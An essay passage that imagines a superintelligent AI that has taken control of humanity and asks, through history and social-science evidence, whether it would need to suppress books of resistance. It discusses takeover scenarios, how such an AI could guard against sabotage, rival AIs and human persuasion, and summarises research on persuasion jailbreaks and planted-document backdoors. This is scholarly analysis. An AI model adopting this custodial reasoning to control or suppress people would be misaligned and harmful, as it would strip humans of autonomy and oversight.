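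Even active research could not keep up this pace indefinitely, because at sixfold a year, a training run of 10^26 operations would shrink to a single operation in about 33 years.

The efficiency gains humans have already made in training AI could be hard to take away. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program for training a small language model, consists mainly of two files of about 300 lines each. Many Muslims have memorised the whole Quran, which has more than 70,000 words, so a determined person could memorise 600 lines of code. Confiscating "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the design nanoGPT uses, would not make people forget it, although those who understood it would grow old and their students might learn less.

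Written instructions leave out much of the practical skill needed to build a weapon. The United States made a secret material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads until 1989. When it wanted more about a decade later, it had few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, so engineers spent years learning to make it again. In "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with weapons designers to argue that if people stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill could die out even if the physics remained in textbooks. Building AI probably involves skills of this kind, and making advanced chips certainly does. After a few generations without practice, humans might pose much less of a threat to a custodian.

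### An AI worked out in the head

The "Ramanujan-like figure" of the 2022 exchange would face the same difficulty. Srinivasa Ramanujan had little formal training, but at about sixteen he borrowed George Carr's *Synopsis*, a collection of several thousand mathematical results with few proofs, and taught himself by working through it. Someone designing an AI in their head would probably need a technical book like Carr's, and Locke's political writings would not help them do it.

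Suppose this person succeeded, and friends had memorised the design. People can run a program without a computer. In 1952, Alan Turing followed his own chess program on paper to play a game, which the program lost. Each move took him about half an hour.

A language model is far harder to run on paper. One with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about two billion additions and multiplications to produce one word or part of a word. A person who did one calculation every five seconds and never slept would take over 300 years. A thousand people sharing the work perfectly would take nearly four months. Training the model would take vastly more arithmetic than using it.

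A home-made machine would not help much either. Konrad Zuse built one of the first programmable computers, the Z1, in his parents' flat between 1936 and 1938, mostly from sheet metal. It ran at about one cycle a second. To run anything like a modern AI, people would need chips they had hidden before the confiscation, stolen from the custodian, or made in a factory it had overlooked.

Even if humans managed to build a rival AI, it might not free them. They had their full scientific establishment when they built the first superintelligence, and they failed to make it share their aims. A second one, built in secret on stolen chips, would probably share them no better. Desperate people might take the chance anyway. The rival would be about as dangerous to the custodian whether or not it shared human aims, so the custodian would have more reason to prevent this than any other means of resistance.

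### Sabotage

People could also try to damage what the custodian runs on, but success would depend partly on knowing where to strike. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy-water cells at the Vemork plant, on which the German nuclear programme relied, though the Germans had the plant working again within months. The commandos knew where to strike partly because Leif Tronstad, a chemist who had helped to plan the heavy-water plant, had escaped to Britain and briefed them.

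Vemork was worth attacking because Germany had no comparable source of heavy water. A careful custodian would avoid having anything like it. Suppose it kept ten sites, any one of which could run everything, and saboteurs had a one-in-ten chance of destroying each. If the attempts were independent, the chance of destroying all ten would be

0.1^10,

or one in ten billion. The weak point of this sum is independence. Ten sites built to one design might all fail for one reason, in which case the chance would be closer to one in ten.

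To find such a shared flaw, humans would need very advanced technical knowledge of machines they did not design and may not understand. Once the custodian had spread beyond Earth, saboteurs also could not reach most of its sites. Events such as vacuum collapse are possible exceptions, because the damage would not depend on the size of the attacker. Physicists do not know whether anyone could ever cause vacuum collapse, and it would kill the people who did.

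Small acts of sabotage are much easier, and people would probably manage some. Breaking a camera or burning a warehouse would cause the custodian some loss without endangering its rule.

### Outside allies

Weak rebels have often won because somebody strong helped them. The American colonists got most of the gunpowder for the first years of their war from abroad, much of it from France. In *Common Sense* (1776), Thomas Paine argued that France and Spain would not help the colonists if they meant only to reconcile with Britain, and that foreign courts would regard them as rebels until they declared independence. The pamphlet is a clear example of ideas of resistance, and it helped the colonists obtain the means to resist, because a declaration of independence gave foreign governments somebody to deal with.

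People controlled by a single AI would have no outside ally. The most plausible ally is another powerful AI, and whether one exists depends on how the takeover went. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, considers a scenario in which several AIs compete in an industrial race and cannot coordinate. He also mentions that an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a transitional period. An AI that wanted human help against its competitors might protect people or even arm them.

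Allying with one AI against another would be dangerous for humans. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, since an AI at war might seize resources that people need to live. The allied AI would also have little reason to stay loyal once it had won or made peace.

The other candidates are the alien buyers that Greenblatt and Soares discussed. If they exist, they are probably very far away, and the custodian would control every transmitter strong enough to reach them. It would also meet them before humans did. Humans might benefit from that meeting, but they could do almost nothing to bring it about.

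### The custodian's own agents

The drone police in the forum proposals are superintelligent. If every person had several of them, people would live in constant contact with minds that had power over them and might conceivably listen to them. A custodian would have to worry about the drones' opinions, as Hume's sultan did about those of his mamluks, only if the drones could come to want something it did not.

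One reader of Soares's post thought the threat from human inventors was overrated, because a superintelligence is much better at building superintelligences than humans are and so has more to fear from the ones it builds itself. Human developers have not found a reliable way to give an AI the aims they intend. A superintelligence would be far better at this, but it might also be building agents cleverer than any that humans ever tried to control.

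Some evidence suggests that texts can change how an AI behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct to about zero on a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases very similar to the test raised the model's score on that test but didn't improve its results in separate audits, so explanations and stories apparently carried over to new situations better than practice on similar cases.

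Drawing conclusions about a custodian's agents from these experiments requires a large leap. The researchers chose the texts and ran the training, while humans under a custodian could only talk to the agents or leave books where the agents might read them. The models were also much weaker than a superintelligence, and nobody knows whether its agents would learn in a similar way.

Persuasion can get present AI systems to break their rules without any training. In "How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them" (2024), Yi Zeng and colleagues rewrote harmful requests using 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as appeals to authority and emotion. Within ten attempts, they got GPT-4 and two other models to comply in over 92% of cases. Those models are now old, and getting a model to break a rule in a single conversation falls far short of winning its loyalty. Even an AI that had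 been won over would be an unreliable ally if its owner could restore it from a backup each evening.

Books could have a more lasting effect if the custodian trained new agents on human writing, perhaps to help them understand the people they guarded. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when it encountered a certain phrase, and that the number needed hardly changed as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is nothing like sympathy for humans, but the result suggests that a small amount of text can matter even in a very large collection. However, a custodian would presumably check what its agents learned from, and it could remove Locke's books from their training without taking the books away from people.

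If the custodian's guards were a million copies of one model, persuasion could be either much more or much less dangerous to it. Human guards differ, so an argument that persuades one may not persuade another, whereas an argument that works on one copy may work on all of them. But the custodian could test every argument it could think of on one copy before deploying the rest. Since it would be better than people at inventing arguments, it would probably find most of the dangerous ones first.

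If humans tried to persuade their superintelligent guards, the guards might well persuade them instead, since they would be far more persuasive than the humans and would talk with them every day.

### Textbooks and manifestos

During the Second World War, British officers held in Colditz Castle built a full-sized glider behind a false wall in an attic. Bill Goldfinch and Jack Best designed it with the help of *Aircraft Design*, a two-volume work by C. H. Latimer-Needham that they found in the prison library. The guards never discovered the glider. The war ended before anyone could fly it, but a replica flew successfully in 2000. A book with no political content had helped prisoners build an aircraft while they were held behind walls by armed guards who could search any room.

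Like the glider, rival AIs and sabotage require technical knowledge. Someone who wants to build an AI in secret needs to know about algorithms and chips, and a saboteur needs to know how the custodian's machines work. Neither would learn this from Locke or Zweig. A custodian whose only concern was to prevent these two forms of resistance could remove the engineering books, monitor the chips, and leave the philosophy books in place.

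Political ideas are more useful for winning allies and agents, because both have to be persuaded. Paine's readers needed arguments they could present to France. People trying to win over a guard would need reasons for it to disobey, and the literature of resistance is the largest collection of such reasons that humans have. Technical knowledge would help too, since someone who understood how the guards learned would have a better idea of what to say to them.

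Secret projects also need people who trust each other, which complicates the division. A lone genius could perhaps design an AI, but it would take a group to hide chips, pass on a memorised program and keep quiet about it for decades. Such a group could learn how to organise from James's *The Black Jacobins*, which has a few pages on the meetings where rebels planned the rising in Saint-Domingue. Engineering manuals don't cover this, so a custodian might class the book with the textbooks, mostly because of those pages.

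## Whether ideas lead people to seek means

A group that plans to hide chips for decades has to start with someone who looks for a way out. The suppression argument depends on the claim that ideas of resistance produce such people. But people might start looking because they are hungry, frightened or ambitious, and adopt the ideas afterwards to explain themselves. If so, a custodian would gain little by suppressing Locke's writings. The only evidence on this comes from people ruled by other people, not by a superintelligence.

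### A slave who learned to read

The best-known case in favour of the claim is in *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, An American Slave* (1845). Douglass grew up enslaved in Maryland, and as a boy he worked in the Baltimore house of Hugh and Sophia Auld. Sophia taught him the alphabet and some short words until Hugh found out and stopped the lessons, telling her they were unlawful and unsafe. Hugh had about as much legal power over Douglass as one person can have over another, but he still saw teaching him to read as a threat. Douglass remembered him saying that reading would "forever unfit him to be a slave" and make him unmanageable and unhappy.

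Douglass went on learning from white boys in the street, giving them bread in return. He told them he had as good a right to be free as they had. At about twelve, when the thought of being a slave for life had begun to weigh on him, he got hold of *The Columbian Orator*, a schoolbook of speeches. In one of its dialogues, a slave who has run away three times argues with his master so well that the master frees him. Douglass wrote that the book put into words thoughts he had often had but could not express. So he was discontented before he read it, and the book made his discontent clearer and stronger.

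At first this only made him miserable. He wrote that reading had opened his eyes to the pit he was in, "but to no ladder upon which to get out". Later two Irishmen advised him to run away to the north. He resolved to do so, but to learn to write first, because he might need to forge a pass. In 1836 he wrote passes for himself and several companions, but somebody betrayed the plan before they left. He escaped in 1838, travelling partly by train with papers he had borrowed from a free Black sailor.

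Douglass closely resembles the reader in the suppression argument, but literacy was itself one of his means of resistance. A slave who could write could forge a pass, so Auld had a reason to stop the lessons even if Douglass never read about freedom. Douglass also wrote the *Narrative* while working as a speaker for an anti-slavery society, whose supporters would have liked a story in which a schoolbook helped a slave defeat a slaveholder.

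Harriet Tubman escaped from Maryland in 1849 and went back about thirteen times to bring out some seventy others. She never learned to read, but she knew the story of Moses from hearing it, so her case is better evidence that people can do without books than that they can do without ideas. Douglass's case shows that reading can help start a search for means, but not how often it does, because slaves who read, despaired and stayed mostly left no memoirs.

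### Whether rebels lack motives or means

Researchers on civil war compare countries where rebellions broke out with countries where none did, so that they don't learn only from people who acted. In *Beyond greed and grievance*, Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009) made this comparison using data on up to 208 countries and 84 outbreaks of civil war between 1965 and 2004. They found little evidence that motives could account for the risk of war. They propose instead that rebellion will occur wherever it is financially and militarily feasible, and that the cause the rebels fight for depends on which leader takes the opportunity first.

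On this view, most people who would like to rebel cannot afford to. Collier and colleagues cite an estimate that the Tamil Tigers, a fairly small rebel army in Sri Lanka, spent between $200 million and $350 million a year, at least a fifth of the GDP of the area they controlled. The British Conservative Party, then a well-funded opposition, spent about $50 million, or 0.002% of Britain's GDP. As a share of the economy, the Tigers needed some 10,000 times as much.

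The researchers separate means from motives by looking for conditions that affect only one of them. Mountains, for example, can hide a rebel army but give hardly anyone a reason to join it.

James Fearon and David Laitin had already reached a similar view in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003). They found that, among countries with similar incomes, those with more ethnic or religious diversity were no more likely to have civil wars. They attributed the wars to conditions that favour guerrillas, such as weak governments, unstable politics and rough terrain. They added that 500 to 2,000 guerrillas can keep a war going for years, so the average level of anger in a population may not matter much.

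If that is right, every country already has enough people who would rebel if they could. A custodian that took away the means of rebellion would have no reason to take away the books as well. If it left some means available, removing the books would not help much, because somebody would use those means anyway.

Other researchers replied that this work had measured grievances badly. *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2014) argues that the usual indicators miss political exclusion and inequality between groups. The Gini coefficient, for example, measures income inequality among individuals, so two countries can have the same coefficient even if the poor in one come from every ethnic group and the poor in the other all belong to the same one. People in the second country are much more likely to share a complaint.

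Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local wealth. They found that in highly unequal societies, both rich and poor groups fought more often than groups close to the country's average. They argue that inequality becomes a grievance only when people compare their group with another, judge the difference unjust and blame somebody for it. Ideas of resistance could help people do all three, but the study measured wealth and fighting, not what people read or believed.

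Neither side's results rule out an effect of ideas. Ideas of resistance circulate in every country in the data, so they cannot explain why one country has a war and another does not, even if no war could start without them. A custodian that removed all such ideas would be doing something none of these governments managed. A conflict also counts as a civil war in the main dataset that Collier and colleagues used only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, so a small conspiracy, such as ten people with a stolen chip, would not appear in it.

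### Books and the French Revolution

Historians have searched harder for the effect of books in France before 1789 than almost anywhere else. Theda Skocpol thought that ideas did little to start the Revolution, and she quoted the abolitionist Wendell Phillips's remark that "Revolutions are not made; they come." In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) she compared France, Russia and China, and argued that each old regime broke down because it could not keep up with stronger rivals abroad. In France, landowners blocked the taxes that might have saved the monarchy. Once the state was paralysed, peasants who had long had reasons to revolt could do so.

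William Sewell answered her in "Ideologies and Social Revolutions" (1985). He accepted that a financial crisis had crippled the monarchy, but argued that ideas turned the crisis into a revolution and shaped what people did next. On the night of 4 August 1789, nobles and clergy in the National Assembly renounced their privileges one after another. Within a few years the revolutionaries had replaced the provinces, the calendar, and the weights and measures. Many other states have gone bankrupt without changes like these.

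Skocpol gave ideas a larger role when she wrote about Iran in 1982. The shah had lost no war and his army was intact when huge crowds came out against him in 1978, and she conceded that a mass movement had deliberately made this revolution. She thought Shia Islam had given the movement both a network of mosques and clerics and a story of martyrdom that helped people face soldiers. It is hard to say how far the movement would have got with only the means, which the network supplied, or only the idea, which came from the story.

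Sewell's argument is less alarming for a custodian than it sounds, because he was explaining what people did when their government was already failing. A superintelligence that did not borrow money or depend on landowners would probably never give its subjects that opportunity.

Robert Darnton made a stronger claim for books. For *The Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* (1995), he compiled a list of 720 forbidden works from the papers of a Swiss publisher that supplied French booksellers illegally and from other records. Many were pornography or scandal about the court, and one of the best-sellers was a scurrilous life of Madame du Barry, the mistress of Louis XV. Rousseau's *Social Contract*, the obvious candidate for a book that caused the Revolution, seems to have had far fewer readers. Darnton argued that the scandalous books taught people to see the monarchy as a decayed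 despotism, so they understood the political crisis of 1787 and 1788 in those terms.

Roger Chartier had already questioned this kind of argument in *The Cultural Origins of the French Revolution* (1990). Nobles and royal officials, many of whom later fled or opposed the Revolution, bought the same books as future revolutionaries. Readers could also enjoy a scandalous pamphlet without believing it. Chartier thought many French people had stopped revering the king before these books sold widely, which may partly explain why the books sold. He also suggested that the revolutionaries had, in a sense, invented the Enlightenment by later choosing certain writers as their forerunners.

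Chartier's point about the nobles shows that a book does not determine what its reader will do. That refutes the idea that books alone made the Revolution, but the suppression argument depends only on some readers going looking for means, which can be true even if thousands of nobles read Rousseau and did nothing.

Fear of royal troops gave Parisians a more immediate reason to look for weapons in July 1789 than anything they had read, and it is enough to explain their search. The troops had gathered around the city, and on 11 July the king dismissed Jacques Necker, a popular minister. Three days later a crowd took about 30,000 muskets from the Invalides, a military hospital, and went on to the Bastille because it held the gunpowder. Darnton could still reply that people were readier to expect a massacre because of what they had read about their rulers, and we probably cannot tell from the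 surviving documents which of the two historians is right.

### When people can read what they like

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang report an experiment on access to censored information among students in Beijing. According to their 2018 draft, which has the same main results, they recruited 1,807 students in November 2015 and set aside the 331 who already used tools to get round China's internet censorship. They gave 963 of the remaining 1,476, chosen at random, such a tool free for eighteen months.

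They also encouraged 650 of those 963 to read foreign news. For two months, these students received newsletters about blocked news sites. For the next two months, they could take four short quizzes, each worth $2.50, whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who received the tool without encouragement ever activated it, and as a group they spent virtually no time on foreign news sites. Fear of surveillance does not seem to explain this, since most of the men and most of the women used the tool at least once to look at pornography. If people in custody were like these students, hardly any of them would read Locke even if their custodian allowed it.

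East Germans made much more use of the foreign material they could get. Most of them watched West German television, and scholars long assumed that it had weakened the communist government. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) tested this using a secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter before the Berlin Wall opened. People who disliked the government may have been keener to watch, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading. Instead, the study compared the district around Dresden, which the signal barely reached, with places that had better reception.

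In the seven other districts surveyed, 98% of those who answered watched West German television at least occasionally, against 32% in the Dresden district. In its simplest form, the estimate of what viewing did to people who watched only because they could is

(support for the regime elsewhere − support in Dresden) / (0.98 − 0.32).

A gap of 0.1 points between the districts would thus mean an effect of about 0.15 points on those viewers. Using this simple method on three questions about support for the regime, each answered on a four-point scale, Kern and Hainmueller found that West German television raised its viewers' support by 0.15 to 0.22 points. The estimates rose to between 0.19 and 0.26 points after they adjusted for differences such as age and parents' occupations.

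Entertainment was probably the main reason. Viewing raised young people's satisfaction with their leisure by about 0.4 on a five-point scale, and other surveys showed that East Germans watched mainly for entertainment. News programmes may still have had the opposite effect on some viewers, since the study measures only the combined effect of all programmes.

The researchers also looked at applications to leave the country, which are closer to a search for means than opinions are. Within the Dresden district, counties without West German television had about 6.0 applications a year per thousand residents between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception. In the town of Weissenberg, local officials reported that residents withdrew every application after illegally putting up a satellite dish. The officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they may have exaggerated.

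Comfort had the opposite effect on Douglass. He wrote that whenever his condition improved, he wanted freedom more and started thinking of plans to get it. He may have been unusual, or perhaps his reading had already changed what he wanted.

### What reading changed

The encouraged students in Beijing read much more than the others. While the quizzes were running, those who had activated the tool spent 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site. They kept reading when the payments stopped, and at the end of the experiment 23% of the encouraged group paid to renew their access. Chen and Yang think most students had underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. In later surveys, the encouraged students valued and trusted foreign news outlets more than they had at the start.

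Reading also changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, the encouraged students' trust in China's central government was 1.58 points lower than that of students who had not read foreign news. Asked to guess economic growth in 2017 with money at stake, they predicted 5.9%, 0.9 percentage points less than the others did. They were also more likely to say that the political system needed fundamental change.

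Students who had been reading foreign news were no more likely than the others to say that they had joined a protest, but they were more likely to plan to leave. About 21% of the other students intended to apply to graduate schools abroad, and the figure was 13.5 percentage points higher among those who read foreign news. This is the best experimental support for the suppression argument's premise, because a place at a foreign university is a means of escape and the students started looking for one after reading forbidden material.

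The study has weaknesses. Students who planned to leave China may not have gone, and about a quarter of the original participants had dropped out by the final survey. The students who read foreign news also came to think better of the American economy, so some of them may have been drawn to America more than they wanted to get away from China. And they read mostly news, from which people can learn where to go as well as why, whereas from Locke they can learn only why.

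In this experiment, encouragement got students to read, and the reading changed their attitudes. The knowledge did not spread far by itself. When a student followed the foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. In a simple model that Chen and Yang built from these figures, free access for many more students would barely weaken the censorship, while encouraging all of them would eventually inform the whole student population. A custodian might therefore worry more about teachers who tell people what is worth reading, or about anyone like the small monkey in Sharp's fable, than about its libraries.

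### Protest and coordination

In December 2011, tens of thousands of Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) asked whether VK, Russia's largest social network, had increased participation. Of the 625 cities they studied, which excluded Moscow and St Petersburg, 133 had a protest on the first weekend after the election.

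Cities with many VK users might have been more rebellious anyway, so the researchers needed a cause of VK use that was unrelated to politics. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 while he was a student at St Petersburg State University. He first opened it to other students there, who drew in friends and relatives at home. Cities that happened to send more students to the university while Durov was there still had more users in 2011. The number of students a city sent several years earlier or later made no such difference.

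Enikolopov and colleagues use this accident to estimate that 10% more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%.

VK had this effect because people could use it to organise, not because it turned them against the government. Users had set up VK groups or events for the protests in 87 of the 133 cities that had them. The effect was also larger in bigger cities, where organising is harder. Most political posts before the election were neutral, and many were jokes. Where VK had more users, support for the ruling party was higher, and shortly before the election fewer people said they might join a protest.

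The researchers then looked at cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook. News of the fraud was available on both networks, so a split should not have mattered if news was bringing people out. But people on different networks could not easily plan together, and in cities of more than 100,000, a moderately larger split went with 37% fewer protesters. (This last result is only a correlation.)

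So the effect came mostly from easier coordination, and organisation is one of the means a custodian could take away while leaving people their books. The Russians still needed something to be angry about. Videos of ballot-stuffing appeared only after the election, and the researchers acknowledge that these may have moved people in a way that earlier posts had not.

Knowing that others are protesting does not always bring more people out. The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog, described an article in which Kern compared similar East German counties with and without West German television, which had broadcast news of the 1989 protests. He found no support for the common belief that the broadcasts helped the protests spread. In "Protests as Strategic Games" (2019), Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some Hong Kong students how many of their fellow students planned to join a march.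 Contrary to Granovetter's threshold model, those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt less needed.

### With no means in sight

Everyone in these studies who went looking for means had some within reach. Douglass could get on a train, and free states were less than a day away. The Beijing students could apply to universities abroad. East Germans could ask to leave, though they risked their jobs by doing so. The Russians could meet in a city square. None of these people faced superintelligent drones that outnumbered them several to one.

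Humans in custody might have nothing comparable, and the same books could then affect them differently. For a time after reading *The Columbian Orator*, Douglass knew what was wrong but saw no way out, and he often wished he were an animal so that he could stop thinking about it. He began to hope when he read in a Baltimore newspaper that people in the north were petitioning Congress to abolish slavery. People under a custodian would have no such outside opposition to read about. They might stay in despair for the rest of their lives or stop reading such books because it hurt, and the custodian would have nothing to fear in either case.

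But people sometimes search for a long time for something nobody has ever found. Alchemists tried to turn base metals into gold for more than a thousand years without success. In 1669 one alchemist, Hennig Brand of Hamburg, boiled down a large quantity of urine in the hope of making gold and discovered phosphorus, which armies later put in bombs. The alchemists wanted wealth and many had patrons, so they are a poor guide to how many readers of Locke would keep looking for a way out. But Brand's discovery shows that people looking for something that does not exist can find something dangerous instead.

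## What controllers with overwhelming power have done about ideas

No ruler has had as large an advantage over people as a superintelligence would have. But slaveholders, colonial governments and prison officials have ruled people who had almost no chance of beating them in an open fight. They had to decide what those people could read, usually without knowing how many readers would act on it. For each case, the relevant facts are how large the ruler's advantage was, which means of resistance the ruler removed, which ideas the ruler allowed, and what happened afterwards. If the tolerance argument describes how controllers behave, those with the largest advantage should have worried least about books.

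### Cremutius Cordus and the emperor

According to Tacitus (*Annals* 4.34–35), the historian Aulus Cremutius Cordus stood trial before the Roman Senate in AD 25 for publishing a history that praised Brutus and called Cassius the last of the Romans. Brutus and Cassius had led the murder of Julius Caesar in the hope of saving the Republic, and they had been dead for more than sixty years. In the speech Tacitus gives him, Cordus says his accusers are prosecuting his words because he is innocent of any criminal deed. He then starved himself to death, and the Senate ordered his books burned.

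The emperor Tiberius had about 25 legions, and his Praetorian Guard lived in a camp on the edge of Rome. Senators no longer commanded armies, as Brutus and Cassius had, so a reader of Cordus could do little to restore the Republic. Yet the previous emperor, Augustus, had tolerated the same history. Suetonius reports that Cordus had read from it with Augustus in the audience. Augustus had more reason than Tiberius to fear the book, because he had fought Brutus and Cassius and ruled people who remembered the Republic.

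The prosecution probably had more to do with a personal quarrel than with any danger from readers. Meier explains in *Das Ende des Cremutius Cordus und die Bedingungen für Historiographie* that Cordus had made an enemy of Sejanus, the powerful commander of the Guard, whose henchmen were the accusers. Seneca adds that when the Senate voted to put a statue of Sejanus in Pompey's theatre, Cordus said that now the theatre really was ruined. Vanity may also have played a part. In Classical Wisdom's English text of the *Annals*, Tacitus introduces the trial by remarking that people who resemble the villains of a history take it as a personal reproach.

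The burning failed because people hid copies, and Tacitus mocked rulers who think their power today can erase what the next age will remember. The next emperor, Caligula, let the work circulate again, as Wisse notes, though the version people read later in the century lacked the passages that had ruined its author. In AD 41 officers of the Guard killed Caligula, though nothing connects the murder with the book. Some senators evidently still had the idea of a republic and talked of restoring it, but the Guard decided the outcome by making Claudius emperor.

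### The slave states after 1829

American slaveholders had a larger advantage over their slaves than Tiberius had over the Senate. State laws barred slaves from owning guns, travelling without a pass or meeting without white supervision, and armed patrols enforced these laws. Their advantage was still less secure than it looks from the laws alone, since slaves were about 54% of South Carolina's population in 1830 and lived in or near their owners' houses.

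In September 1829 David Walker, a free Black man who sold clothes in Boston, published his *Appeal to the Coloured Citizens of the World*, in which he told slaves they had a right to resist and should be ready to kill for their freedom. In December a ship's steward brought sixty copies to Savannah, and the police seized them. Within weeks Georgia's legislature made it a capital crime to bring in writings that might incite slaves to revolt, ordered ships with Black sailors into quarantine, and banned teaching slaves to read.

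North Carolina banned such teaching the following year. Its legislators made the suppression argument in the statute itself, stating that teaching slaves to read and write tended "to excite dissatisfaction in their minds" and to produce rebellion. They exempted arithmetic, which made slaves more useful to their owners and presumably caused less dissatisfaction.

The revolt the legislators feared came in August 1831, in Southampton County, Virginia. Nat Turner and his followers killed about 55 white people in two days. Militiamen and mobs then killed dozens of Black people, many of whom had taken no part in the revolt. Turner could read and knew the Bible well, but he said visions and signs in the sky had moved him to act, and there is no evidence that he had read Walker. Virginia's governor, John Floyd, still blamed northern agitators and Black preachers. In 1832 the state banned all Black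 people, enslaved or free, from preaching.

Slaveholders had reasons for these laws besides a fear of ideas. A slave who could write could forge a pass, as Douglass did. Slaveholders also had opponents outside the South, and *Free Their Minds*, a *Columbia Law Review* note on prison censorship, cites a history that explains the laws against literacy as a response to abolitionism in the North. Even so, Georgia's legislators threatened people with death for circulating writings like Walker's pamphlet, which gave no instructions for making weapons or planning an attack.

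No slave revolt in the next thirty years matched the size of Turner's, but revolts of that size had been rare before the laws too. The Civil War is better evidence of what the laws achieved. At most about one slave in ten could read when it began. As the Union army advanced, hundreds of thousands of slaves escaped to it, and about 180,000 Black men, most of them former slaves, served in it. Keeping people illiterate had not made them content to stay. They acted once they had somewhere to go and an army to join.

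### British India

Officials in India argued for decades about whether English books were dangerous. In 1853, John Clark Marshman, a journalist who had lived in Bengal, told a parliamentary committee that a director of the East India Company had objected in the 1790s to sending schoolmasters to India, because he thought Britain had just lost America through the folly of allowing schools and colleges there.

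Thomas Macaulay, a leading promoter of English education in India, accepted that it might end British rule. He told the House of Commons in 1833 that Indians educated in European knowledge might one day demand European institutions, and that this would be "the proudest day in English history". His brother-in-law Charles Trevelyan made a more practical case in *On the Education of the People of India* (1838). He argued that Indians would get rid of the British either by sudden revolt or by slow reform, and that those who had read English authors would choose reform, which would take much longer.

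The rebellion of 1857 seemed to support Trevelyan. Most of the Bengal army mutinied after soldiers heard that the army had greased their new cartridges with beef and pork fat. Few of the rebels had attended English schools, and most Indians who had attended them did not join the rebellion. After crushing the rebellion, the British raised the share of British soldiers in the army and kept nearly all the artillery in British hands. They also kept teaching English literature and history at the three universities they had founded in 1857.

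In 1878 the viceroy, Lord Lytton, restricted weapons and newspapers within a few days of each other. The Arms Act required Indians, but not Europeans, to have a licence for a gun. The Vernacular Press Act let magistrates demand a bond from publishers of newspapers in Indian languages and confiscate their presses if they printed anything likely to stir up disaffection. Publishers could not appeal to a court. Newspapers in English were exempt, so the Calcutta paper *Amrita Bazar Patrika* began publishing in English. The law therefore did not apply to Indians who wrote in English, who were the most likely to have read John Stuart Mill. Lytton's successor, Lord Ripon, repealed the Press Act within four years, but the Arms Act outlasted British rule.

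British India is an imperfect example of a secure ruler tolerating ideas. The British kept control of guns for nearly seventy years and gave up control of newspapers after four, but they censored again when nationalism grew. In 1910 they passed a harsher press law and banned *Hind Swaraj*, a short book on self-rule by Mohandas Gandhi, who had trained as a barrister in London. India became independent in 1947 under leaders who had learned much of their political language from English books.

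This is the best case in this section that ideas a ruler tolerates can end his rule. The nationalists won without matching British weapons, mainly because Britain depended on Indian taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. A custodian that needed none of these would not have been vulnerable to the nationalists. Trevelyan might still have been right about the delay, since independence came more than a century after his book.

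### A prison history without the map

Prisons are a closer analogy to custody under a superintelligence, because the guards control the gates, the food and the post, and the state can always send more armed men. According to *Free Their Minds*, 1,281 prisoners took over the Attica Correctional Facility in New York State on 9 September 1971. One of their main demands was an end to censorship. On the fourth day state forces retook the prison, killing 29 prisoners and nine hostages, and a tenth hostage died the following month.

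In 2016 the historian Heather Ann Thompson published *Blood in the Water*, a Pulitzer Prize-winning history of the Attica prison uprising. New York banned the book from its prisons. Reason's *Pulitzer Prize-Winning Book on Prison Uprisings Banned in New York Prisons* reports that the ban was officially meant to keep out material advocating "acts of disobedience" towards prison staff. Thompson replied that much of the book was about how the authorities could have avoided violence.

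She sued in March 2022. In July the state told the court that it would admit the paperback with a two-page map of Attica removed. It cited the "passage of time" as the reason for the change (Kim, 2023, *Prison Book Bans and Lessons from Attica*), although the uprising was already 45 years old when the ban began. Officials kept the map out for security reasons, according to the Associated Press (2022).

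The two sides settled in June 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* (2023) lets prisoners own the paperback and requires the state to keep two copies, supplied by Thompson, in each of its 44 prisons. Staff may remove the map, but they must then photocopy the dedication to the people killed and wounded at Attica, which is on the back of one of the map's pages, and put the copy in the book. Prisoners can therefore read several hundred pages on how other prisoners seized Attica, and who died, but cannot see the prison's layout.

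This outcome clearly separates ideas from means, but the officials did not arrive at it by themselves. They had kept the whole book out for six years and gave way only after the lawsuit, in a settlement that admits no wrongdoing. The ban also wasn't needed to keep New York's prisons safe. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Thompson v. Annucci*, Thompson's complaint pointed out that several other states already let prisoners read the book.

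*Reading Between the Bars*, a 2023 survey by the free-expression group PEN America, suggests that New York's first decision was more typical than its second. Every state prison system bans some books for their content, and 28 keep lists of banned titles. Florida's list had 22,825 entries, Texas's had 10,265, and New York's had 5,356 in 2019. Sexual content was the most common reason for a ban, followed by security. In Louisiana, for example, staff had banned 2,097 of 3,173 titles (about 66%) for being sexually explicit and 584 (about 18%) as threats to security.

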